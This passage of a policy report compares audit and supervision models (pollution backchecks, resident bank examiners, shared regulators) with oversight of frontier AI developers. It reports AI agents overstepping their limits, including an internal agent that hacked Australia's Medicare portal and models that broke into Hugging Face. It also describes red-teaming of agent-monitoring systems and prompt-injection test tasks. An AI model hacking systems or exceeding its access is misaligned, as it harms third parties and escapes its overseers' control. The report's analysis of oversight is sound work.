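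None of the American arrangements includes any of Gujarat's four changes: random assignment, a fixed fee from a central pool, backchecks and bonuses for accuracy. SB 813's "market rates" wouldn't guarantee an adequate fee. In Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for the measurements because plants only wanted a certificate, and an AI developer that only wants a certificate will also look for a cheap one.

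The EU comes closest, because the experts don't need the developer's goodwill to get work or money. It has no equivalent of the engineering colleges, though, so the Commission might not find out if its experts were careless.

### When the auditor's tools belong to the audited company

METR relied on OpenAI's tools for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, whereas a pollution auditor can bring their own instruments. OpenAI gave METR the computing credits for free, Stan reported, and the model that read most of the evidence came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

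Auditors have always depended on their clients for fees, but those fees pay for the auditor's own staff. In this case, the company under investigation supplied the workers. An auditor who needs $400,000 of computing for each inquiry can't easily start the next one unless the developer agrees to provide it again. The auditor can be aware of this without anyone making a threat.

The tool may also share the faults it is looking for, and so miss them. If a family of models has learned to treat some behaviour as normal, agents from that family may overlook it in the transcripts, even without any deception by the model. Two accountants from rival firms would be less likely to miss the same problem.

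When an auditor's agents run on the developer's servers, the developer could see from their questions which incidents the auditor is pursuing before it sees a draft report, unless a contract or a technical barrier prevents this. The developer can also change or withdraw the model halfway through the work.

Public money would remove the gift but not the other problems. A rival developer's model would probably have different blind spots, but using it would mean sending one company's confidential transcripts to a competitor. A model with freely downloadable weights, run on the auditor's own machines, would keep the questions private, but it might be weaker and miss more.

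A cheaper safeguard is for the main tool to read every transcript and a different model, or people, to reread a random sample. METR's credits came to about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, so rereading 130 of them would cost about $40,000. The auditor could also plant transcripts of known misbehaviour. If the tool flagged 45 out of 50, it would be missing about one in ten of that kind. The test would not measure how well the tool catches kinds of misbehaviour that the auditor hadn't thought to plant.

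Neither Californian law mentions free computing. SB 813 lets an auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but it isn't clear that a large donation of computing credits qualifies. The agency could use its criteria to require auditors to buy computing at the normal price or, at a minimum, to disclose what they got for free.

### Rival ways to organise the audits

Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that inspects the auditors. It could be small, because checking an audit takes fewer people than doing one. Its inspectors would come from the same small profession as the auditors, and if they only read the paperwork, they would miss invented results, as they would have in Gujarat. The body would therefore need the power and money to have someone repeat the tests.

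Desai also wants independent quality reviews, minimum qualifications for auditors, and disclosure of commercial ties before an audit starts. Qualifications are hard to set because, as she notes, technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls, and neither kind of experience is enough for every part of an audit. A rule based on accreditation might exclude the small research groups that currently know most about testing models.

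Under a licensing system, such as the one in the House draft, the government would decide what result it wanted, and private verifiers could compete to find the best way to check for it. They would probably find it faster than an agency could. But their customers would be the developers, some of whom would look for the most lenient verifier. Argentina's central bank had this problem with its rating agencies.

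The usual answer, withdrawing the licence of a verifier whose clients cause harm, works poorly if harm is rare. Suppose each verifier has three clients, and each client has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year if verified carelessly and a 5% chance if verified carefully. If the government withdrew a licence after any accident within five years, a careless verifier would lose its licence 79% of the time and a careful one 54%. A verifier would reasonably conclude that keeping its licence depended mostly on luck.

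Insurers could also choose the auditors. If developers had to carry insurance against the harm their models cause, the insurer would lose money when an audit missed a danger, so it would want an honest auditor. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and an audit that costs $5 million would halve the risk. An insurer that covered the whole loss would save an average of $50 million a year in claims, so it would pay for the audit.

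If the policy covered only the first $1 billion, the saving would be $5 million and the insurer would barely break even. Insurers can't cover unlimited losses, so their interest in careful audits is weakest for the worst disasters. The arrangement also depends on victims being able to sue and win. SB 813 doesn't help them much, because failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

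Public bodies could do the audits themselves, which would remove the need to please a client. Newsday (2026) reported that a June executive order lets the US government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews. Until it is published, outsiders can't tell what a reviewed model has passed. Public auditors also have to recruit on government pay, and a public body with few experts may do more good by rechecking private audits than by trying to do them all.

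### Why a reward for each fault can backfire

Because AI test results are often ambiguous, paying auditors for every fault they find would give them a reason to count every doubtful case. If a model had five real faults and produced 20 ambiguous results, an auditor paid per fault would be tempted to report all 25. Only a fifth of them would be real, and regulators and boards would soon learn to ignore the reports.

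A bounty could also make developers less cooperative. OpenAI invited METR back, but a company would be less likely to do that if auditors earned more for each fault they found. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of faults with generous access and 30% with the legal minimum. If a bounty made the auditor work harder and raised the 30% to 40%, but also led the developer to cut access to the minimum, the audit would find 40% of faults instead of 60%.

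Developers who had to give full access couldn't respond this way, so bounties would be safer under European law than under a voluntary accord. Gujarat's bonuses avoided both problems because they rewarded auditors for agreeing with the backchecks. An auditor who exaggerated the pollution would have lost money, just like one who hid it.

### What a backcheck of an AI evaluation would need

In Gujarat, an engineering college could visit a plant two weeks after the auditor and measure emissions from the same chimney. An AI system may have changed by then, so the developer would have to save a copy on the day the audit starts for the second check to use. The copy would need to include the model's weights and the filters, hidden instructions, connected tools and settings that customers get.

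The regulator could record the copy's hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the files and that changes if anyone edits them. An official with no technical training could later compare that code with a newly calculated one to confirm that nobody had altered the copy. Matching codes wouldn't prove that the developer's servers were running those files, so the second team would still need someone on the premises or good technical evidence.

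Freezing the copy also prevents the developer from training the model on the first auditor's questions before the second team arrives. Customers will have moved on to a newer version by then, so a backcheck shows much more about how good the auditor was than about whether the current product is safe.

Both teams also need the same computing budget, because a safeguard that survives 100 attacks may fail after 1,000. Suppose each automated attack has a 0.1% chance of success. A team then has about a 10% chance of finding a way in with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. If the auditor made 5,000 attempts and the backcheckers made only 100, the backcheckers would usually report that the safeguard held, and an honest auditor would appear to have exaggerated the risk.

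Even if both teams made 1,000 attempts, there would be a 47% chance that only one found a way in, although neither had done anything wrong. Comparing pass or fail would be unfair to auditors, so the regulator should compare success rates and agree in advance how far apart they can be.

The table shows the largest gap that chance alone could plausibly produce between two honest teams' results when attacks succeed 5% of the time. A regulator that used this gap as its limit would wrongly flag about one honest auditor in 20.

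| Attempts by each team | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 percentage points |

An auditor might report a success rate of 1% when the true rate is 5%. If the audit and the backcheck each made 1,000 attempts, the gap of about four points would exceed the limit. With 100 attempts each, the gap would fall within the limit, so the cheaper backcheck would clear a seriously misleading report.

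These limits allow only for chance, and a difference in skill between the teams can produce a larger gap. The second team should therefore rerun a sample of the first team's attacks, to check that the auditor made them and recorded the results accurately, and then try new attacks of its own. If the rerun matches but the new attacks do much better, the auditor was probably honest but not very good, which calls for training or a different auditor rather than a fine.

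The developer would know about a backcheck, because it holds the frozen copy, and might warn the auditor. The regulator can ensure that any warning comes too late by choosing which audits to recheck only after the auditors have handed in their reports.

Finding a second team to check the auditors would be harder, because the few groups able to test frontier models may want the same contracts. Gujarat's colleges never competed with the auditors they checked. A public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute would be a natural choice. It would also have a safer place than most to test models for hacking or weapons knowledge, although it had to pause some of its own tests this year.

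With so few developers, the regulator could afford to recheck every audit. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and a developer will hire only a lenient auditor. If the regulator rechecked one audit in five and could prove half of the false reports it examined, an auditor who filed a false report would face a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to deter it. An auditor with three of the six developers as clients would earn $1.5 million a year, so even a three-year ban wouldn't be enough. If the regulator rechecked every audit, the chance would rise to 50%, the penalty would only have to exceed $1 million, and a one-year ban would be enough.

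At the price of the most basic audits, $300,000–600,000, rechecking all six companies once a year would cost $1.8–3.6 million. An annual levy of $1.6 million per company, paid into a fund controlled by the regulator, would cover a $600,000 audit, a recheck at the same price and $400,000 of computing. The six companies would pay $9.6 million a year in total. The expense would be small for them, but a compulsory levy needs a law, and under the accord they can choose their own auditors.

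## Overseers stationed inside the firm

Auditors normally visit a firm for a few weeks and leave. An overseer can also station its own staff there permanently to read the firm's records every day, sit in on meetings and report back. Unlike employees seconded from the firm, who bring its knowledge to the regulator and later return, these residents take their pay and orders from the overseer.

Residents learn things that nobody would put in a report, such as that a team skipped a safety meeting because it was behind schedule. The firm also can't hide problems just before an inspection, because the inspection is continuous. But residents spend most of their working week with the people they have to judge, which could make them less impartial.

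### The central bank's seat on Indian boards

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, has had a nominee on the board of each state-owned bank. According to Sriram (2014), in *Governance reforms in banks*, these boards could in theory pass for a model of good governance because they represented so many public interests. For example, three directors spoke for minority shareholders, and the government, the workers, the officers and the RBI had one seat each.

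Directors vote, so a board seat involves a supervisor more deeply than stationing staff in the firm's offices does. Suppose a bank's board, which includes a nominee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), approves a large loan to a steel company that then stops paying. The RBI's inspectors have to decide whether the bank lent carelessly, although their own colleague may have voted for the loan. If the nominee opposed it, the RBI has to explain why it knew about the loan and did nothing. Either way, a harsh verdict on the bank also reflects badly on the RBI.

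In January 2014 the RBI's governor appointed a committee under P. J. Nayak, a former head of the private Axis Bank, to review how bank boards worked. It was also asked to examine possible conflicts of interest in board seats, including those of regulators, according to an RBI press release. *Inviting Disaster than Suggesting Remedy* (2014), a hostile article in Organiser, reports that the committee recommended that the RBI's nominees step down. The committee also wanted the government to stop appointing directors and cut its stake in the banks below 50%, so the advice about nominees was part of a much more contentious plan to privatise them.

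An AI authority that wants to know what a developer's board discusses could avoid the RBI's difficulty by sending a non-voting observer who reads the board's papers.

### Examiners inside New York's banks

The best-documented resident overseers are the examiners in large American banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. The examiners spent most of their time reading reports from the banks, some of which arrived daily, and regularly met managers to ask how they had reached decisions.

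David Beim, a finance professor, helped introduce this style of supervision. The New York Fed, the central bank's branch for Wall Street, hired him in 1997 to study its examinations, and he suggested monitoring banks continuously instead of examining them once at year-end, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014). Beim (2014) testified to the Senate that he believed the study had significantly changed how examiners worked.

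In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president brought Beim back to investigate what had gone wrong. His team could question anyone, and wrote bluntly because the report was supposed to stay internal. The 27-page report describes a culture of groupthink. According to CU Times (2014), a trade magazine for credit unions, some supervisors had offices inside the major banks but lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, and the New York Fed's culture didn't encourage them to.

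So the examiners were held back more by reluctance to use information than by a lack of it. Some of the people Beim interviewed blamed the examiners' deference on their lack of seniority, training and confidence, according to an article in CU Times (2014). One supervisor told his team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in."

These are the recollections of staff at one regulator just after a disaster, and they don't show how much of the deference came from working inside the bank and how much from timid managers. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, and British banks failed in 2008 as well. Working inside the bank probably made the deference worse without being its main cause.

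The New York Fed responded to the crisis partly by expanding its supervision group, which was growing by about 97 posts, or 18%, according to the *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009). Many recruits came from industry and would need time to develop a supervisor's perspective. Several of the group's key managers also had no background in supervision, so some recruits would have had to learn the job from managers who were new to it.

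Beim's report came to light through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed employee who had secretly recorded meetings there. She claimed that the New York Fed had fired her for following the report's recommendations when it did not follow them itself. Her account is one side of a dispute, but it illustrates why a resident who stays independent of the bank still needs support from her own managers.

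Regulators can rotate resident examiners to stop friendships from forming, but each rotation loses knowledge of the firm. If it takes six months to learn how a firm works, an examiner who stays for two years spends a quarter of that time learning, and one who stays for a year spends half. Regulators can limit the loss by staggering departures. If a team of four replaces its longest-serving member every six months, three members always know the firm and nobody stays longer than two years.

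### The case for watching developers continuously

The case for this arrangement is stronger in AI than in most industries, because much of the danger arises before there is a product to inspect. Developers use their newest models internally, including to build the next ones. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so an audit timed for a model's release would have come too late. A firm can also prepare more easily for a predictable set of questions than for a supervisor who can ask for any document on any day.

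Continuous supervision is expensive, so few industries other than banking and nuclear power have it. Frontier AI has few enough companies to make it affordable. Teams of 15 to 20 at each of the six developers and chipmakers that signed the White House accord would require 90 to 120 people, roughly as many technical staff as Britain's AI Security Institute employs. Few governments could recruit that many, and a ten-person regulator couldn't staff even one team.

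Bank and AI supervisors can often work from their own offices because they mostly read files and talk to staff, whereas nuclear inspectors need to walk around the plant. Work on a model's internals is an exception, since it is safer to keep the internals on the company's premises.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators permanent access, like an employee's, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. The proposal was part of a plan to slow down AI development, and Anthropic committed to granting this access without waiting for its competitors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's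 editorial control.

Amodei argued that without overseers inside the firm, outsiders depend on what a company decides to tell them. Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed writing embedded evaluators into legislation.

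Six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

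The money makes that hard. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times what Congress gives the American testing centre. Banks also pay for their supervisors, but through fees to a regulator, which decides whom to send. Accenture also helps companies and governments use AI, so it presumably wants to stay on good terms with the developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

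The evaluators also have less power than a bank examiner. They can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no law stops the company from ending the arrangement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. This is a better objection to letting Amodei set the pace than to letting evaluators in. Anthropic gives up some secrecy by admitting them, although it also gets to choose them because it designed the arrangement.

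### Friendship and redaction

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, expects evaluators stationed inside a firm to enjoy the Friday staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", Krywko reported. The New York examiners' experience supports both views.

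The interviews that Chiodo values most also bring evaluators close to staff. Evaluators could reduce the risk this closeness creates by interviewing people regularly without working alongside them, or by rotating between companies.

Anthropic kept a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving such a right in the first proposal already gives up too much. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

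METR's first publications since moving in give each side some support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public risk report with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was literally true, but an outsider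 with only that version could not have told how close the figure was to 2.

But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible because the evidence concerned how fast Anthropic does research. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

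This arrangement lacks a reader who has no commercial interest and sees the full report. If a public authority received the unredacted version, a few officials could check whether each redaction matched the reason Anthropic gave for it. They would need help with the technical passages, but far less than they would need to repeat METR's work. The EU AI Office can demand documents from developers under the AI Act, so it could presumably request such a report.

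### Three weeks at OpenAI

Before Amodei's proposal, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI with similar access from 21 July to 11 August. They could see internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

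They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report in addition to the account METR published on 22 October. Like Beim's team, they could include more in a report for insiders than in one for the public, but this time the public got a version without waiting for a lawsuit.

Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR it has since fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, and that METR has not checked this. A resident evaluator could have checked the fixes, but visiting evaluators have to rely on the company's word after they leave, unless it lets them back in.

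Rein had already spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, where he found several weaknesses. The company had fixed some of them by the time METR (2026) described the work in March. Someone who has seen inside two competitors can notice when one falls behind the other. Using the same person at both also means that what the public knows about the two companies depends partly on that person's judgement.

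### Whether staff can speak freely

Evaluators who rely on interviews need staff who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

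The public accounts don't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI acted only because of a legitimate complaint about how someone handled confidential information, its other employees could still conclude that it is safer to say less to evaluators.

Suppose four of the people an evaluator interviews know about a problem, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it. The evaluator then has a 94% chance of hearing about it. If nervousness cuts each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 34%, even with the same access to the building and files and the same list of interviews. The evaluator would also have trouble noticing the change, because an employee who is afraid to speak looks much like one who has nothing to report.

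A regulator could require developers to put in writing, before any evaluator arrives, what staff may discuss and with whom. Staff who kept to those rules would have a defence, and a company with a real complaint could point to the rule that someone broke. Disputes would need to go to someone outside the company, because a developer that interprets its own rules can still punish an employee to deter others. Writing and enforcing such rules takes employment lawyers, whom even a small regulator can hire.

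## Peer networks, shared regulators and reliance on foreign findings

Most countries have no frontier developer where their regulators could send evaluators, but those regulators can get help from abroad. In a peer network, regulators help one another but each makes its own decisions. A shared regulator is a single office that several countries pay for, and they may also let it decide for all of them. Reliance means that a regulator accepts a foreign authority's finding instead of running its own test.

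Peer networks, shared regulators and reliance on foreign findings place very different demands on a small regulator, though politicians tend to call them all international cooperation. Information from a peer network helps only if the regulator's staff can understand it. A shared regulator provides staff who can, but each country gives up some control. Relying on foreign findings takes hardly any technical staff, but it goes wrong if the foreign authority is careless or has a reason to ignore problems.

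### Sharing evidence and reviews

Suppose a trader pushes up a share price in Mumbai through a broker in Dubai, with money from a bank in Zurich. India's securities regulator has no power over the broker or the bank. In 2002 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, created a memorandum under which members collect evidence for one another in cases like this. A member that gets a request supplies trading and bank records, finds out who really owns an account, or takes a statement from a witness.

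To join, an applicant has to show that its law lets it obtain these records and send them abroad, and a country with strict bank secrecy may have to change its law first. Lawyers and legislators can meet this condition without engineers. The arrangement lets regulators send abroad the kind of letter that would have exposed Satyam's invented bank balances, though someone still has to suspect fraud and know which account to ask about.

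Under an AI version, if Brazil asked the American testing centre for OpenAI's internal logs, the centre could only pass the request to OpenAI, because it has no power to demand the logs.

Regulators can also learn from outside reviews. Since 1999 the IMF and the World Bank have sent teams to assess countries' financial systems, often by comparing bank supervision with internationally agreed principles. A critical report can help a supervisor that has asked for more staff without success. But outside reviewers can miss the same problems as local regulators, as the World Bank seems to have done when it ranked Argentina's bank regulation highly before the country's crisis.

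Some networks offer their members little beyond advice. West Africa's telecoms regulators and ministries formed one such network, WATRA, in 2002. *Regionalising Infrastructure Reform in Developing Countries* (Kessides, Noll and Benjamin, 2010) describes it as mainly consultative. It compares countries, gathers data and recommends rules. In 2006, ministers from ECOWAS, the regional bloc, adopted directives based on WATRA's guidelines, but the bloc had no authority to make members comply.

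Sharing findings can even leave regulators knowing less, because each has a reason to let the others do the work. *Can supranational infrastructure regulation compensate for national institutional weaknesses?* (Auriol, Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2017) models this for two countries whose firms have the same underlying costs. Suppose an inquiry costs 40 and has a 50% chance of uncovering those costs, and that knowing them is worth 100 to each country. A regulator on its own would investigate, because the expected benefit of 50 exceeds the cost of 40. If two regulators both investigated and shared what they found, each would have a 75% chance of learning the firms' costs.

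But a regulator that expects the other to investigate gains only 25 points from its own inquiry. Those points are worth 25 and the inquiry costs 40, so it will leave the work to its neighbour. The two countries then save the cost of one inquiry but know no more than before, and if each waits for the other, neither learns anything. If an inquiry cost 20, both would still investigate. Sharing therefore works best when inquiries are cheap, but inquiries into frontier models are expensive.

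### Five Caribbean states and one telephone company

A small country can usually find a few competent commissioners, who need only a general grasp of the issues. Kessides and colleagues think it is harder to staff the office beneath them with economists, engineers, accountants and lawyers. Much of that office's work is the same whatever the size of the country. If regulating a phone company took six specialists, five countries with separate offices would need 30, while a shared office might manage with eight or ten.

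Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines set up a shared telecoms regulator. In the 1990s Cable & Wireless held exclusive licences in all five countries, and the one in St Kitts and Nevis was to run until 2024. The company was guaranteed a 15% return on everything it invested, so it had little reason to invest carefully. In 1998 the five governments agreed on common telecoms rules and on renegotiating the licences. A treaty in 2000 created the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL), the first regional telecoms regulator in the world.

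ECTEL's member states pool expertise more than power. ECTEL designs the licensing system, advises and makes recommendations. A national commission in each state issues licences, collects fees, settles disputes and enforces the rules, with ECTEL's technical help. Each government kept the final say, which presumably made the treaty much easier to sign.

The monopoly ended in 2001, and by the end of 2004 the five states had issued nearly 40 licences to new companies. Mobile phone subscriptions rose from 2.3 per 100 people in 2000 to about 63 in early 2004. The average price of a call to the United States fell by more than 70%. Carana, a consultancy working on a USAID project in the region, estimated the gain to the five states at EC$54 million a year for fixed lines alone.

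These figures don't isolate ECTEL's effect, because they include no comparison with similar islands that stayed outside it. Mobile phones were spreading almost everywhere at the time, and a state that ended its monopoly alone would also have seen prices fall. ECTEL's most likely contribution was that five governments faced one company together, with the same advisers and rules, so the company couldn't easily play them against each other. The figures also stop about four years after the treaty, which is early to look for regulatory capture.

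### How much control to give up

Countries can pool regulation to different degrees. Kessides and colleagues describe four models, taken from a consultancy report on West African telecoms.

| Model | What the regional body does | What national regulators keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised harmonisation | Gathers data, trains staff, advises | Every decision | WATRA |
| Central policy, national implementation | Issues binding directives | Writing them into law and enforcing them | EU directives |
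| Separated jurisdiction | Regulates services that cross borders | Services within the country | US telephone regulation, split between federal and state bodies |
| Centralised harmonisation | Licenses, sets prices, punishes | Supplying data and advice | None given |

One attraction of the models further down the table is that a single government can't easily undo them. A president or minister can tell a national testing centre to stop publishing, but would need the other members to agree before a treaty body could be told the same. They could still withhold money or refuse to lend staff.

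A shared regulator may also be harder to capture. In the model by Auriol and colleagues, each country has its own firm and the shared regulator sets one policy for everyone. A firm that lobbies successfully benefits all the others too, so each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying.

Suppose spending b on lobbying a national regulator earns a firm 20√b. The firm does best by spending 100, which earns it 200. If five countries share a regulator, the firm's own lobbying sways policy only a fifth as much, so spending b earns it 4√b and the best amount to spend falls to 4.

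This protection disappears if the firms lobby together or are all the same firm. Cable & Wireless served all five Caribbean states, so a favour from a shared regulator would have benefited it in all five. If such a company could sway the shared office as easily as a national one, it would earn 100√b from spending b on influence, and would spend 2,500, compared with a total of 500 on five separate regulators. Kessides and colleagues argue that a regional body hears from more interest groups, which tend to cancel each other out. That may hold when rival companies want to enter the market. Frontier developers sell the same models worldwide, so they are closer to Cable & Wireless than to five national firms.

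Some countries lose by joining a shared regulator. In a shared electricity market, a country with expensive power stations may lose business to its neighbours, along with jobs and tax revenue, and it has little reason to agree unless they compensate it. Small members can lose if two or three large ones dominate the regulator's decisions, and countries can lose if their courts and civil service don't suit the standard design. A government may also blame the regulator for its own failures, because voters can't tell who was responsible.

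The main risk of a shared regulator is that it may hire scarce experts away from national agencies. Governments rarely shrink their own agencies when they create a shared one. If a region has ten people who understand the industry and the shared office hires four, the national offices have to manage with six, and the region is no better staffed.

### Home and host regulators

A host regulator can inspect a foreign bank's local branch, but the branch may look healthy while the bank hides losses elsewhere. The host therefore has to rely on the home regulator's view of the whole bank.

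The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991 partly because that trust was misplaced. The group was legally based in Luxembourg, managed mainly from London, and booked much of its business through a company in the Cayman Islands. Luxembourg was formally the home regulator but could not supervise most of the bank, and no other regulator was responsible for the whole group. That July, regulators in several countries jointly closed the bank after its auditors reported massive fraud.

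The following year the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors mainly from rich countries, set minimum standards, under which a capable home authority should supervise every international bank as a single group. If a host regulator decides that the home authority can't do this, it can restrict the bank or keep it out. Under this arrangement, a small host has an easier task, because judging whether a foreign supervisor has the necessary powers and staff is easier than examining a global bank.

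A capable home regulator may still be biased towards its own firms. Auriol and colleagues consider two countries that regulate one firm together and split the cost of its excess profit equally. Country A receives a share α of that profit, and each unit of tax revenue costs citizens 1 + λ. Country A gains from hiding what it knows about the firm whenever its share of the profit exceeds its half of the cost, which means α > (1 + λ)/2.

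Suppose the excess profit is 100 and λ is 0.3, a typical figure for a rich country. Each country pays 50, which costs its citizens 65. If 80 of the profit goes to country A, A gains 15 and country B loses 45. A's regulator could hide the information without anyone there being corrupt, because hiding it is in A's national interest.

The United States is home to most of the leading frontier AI developers and collects most of the benefits, while an accident could do damage anywhere. Americans also use these models heavily, so their government has its own reasons to want them safe. But its testing centre can't compel developers to cooperate and has stopped publishing its evaluations. A host regulator applying the Basel test would probably conclude that the home authority isn't yet able to supervise, but it would have no easy way to keep a chatbot out of its country.

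### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts, tabled in parliament by the government, to reconstruct what followed.

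| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

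OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs, so the amount of data to search may partly explain the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew. It emailed an address for security tips from the public and explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had read parts of the server's program files and settings.

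An OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare portal reached non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He raised the matter in a speech at the UN and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

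The nine days the news took to travel inside the Australian government are the easiest part to fix. Another regulator could avoid most of that delay, without any knowledge of AI, by giving developers a named contact who answers at night and has a list of the people they must call.

The other 83 days depended on the company. Australia has an AI Safety Institute and belongs to the international network of such institutes, but the institute learned of the breach more than a week after word of it reached the government's own mailbox. In a similar case earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki on a German website, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026).

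Australia could have known about the breach in August if American law had required OpenAI to report it on discovery, and an agreement like IOSCO's had required the American authority to pass the report on. California already collects incident reports from developers, though a breach that injured nobody may fall outside its definition. A host country can also require reporting itself, by fining any company that breaks into its systems and doesn't report it within a few days. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

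### The network of AI institutes and its joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India and China have their own institutes but aren't on the list. The network finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026.

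The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a peer network whose members compare methods but don't have to act on each other's findings. Its main work has been three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in 2024, according to the network. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next one, on how well safety tests work in different languages. The network described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

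The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the tests on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). In some fraud tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else.

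Singapore ran the two models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, then sent the records to the other institutes with grading instructions. Kenya's staff wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, including the simulated tools the agents would use, and graded the results in Kiswahili. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. Each model did every task only once per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

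Two other AI models also graded the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient, and they disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A regulator in Nairobi that accepted an automatically graded foreign test could therefore get a reassuring result that a Kiswahili speaker would have rejected. The institutes with the most engineers couldn't easily have done this work without Kenya.

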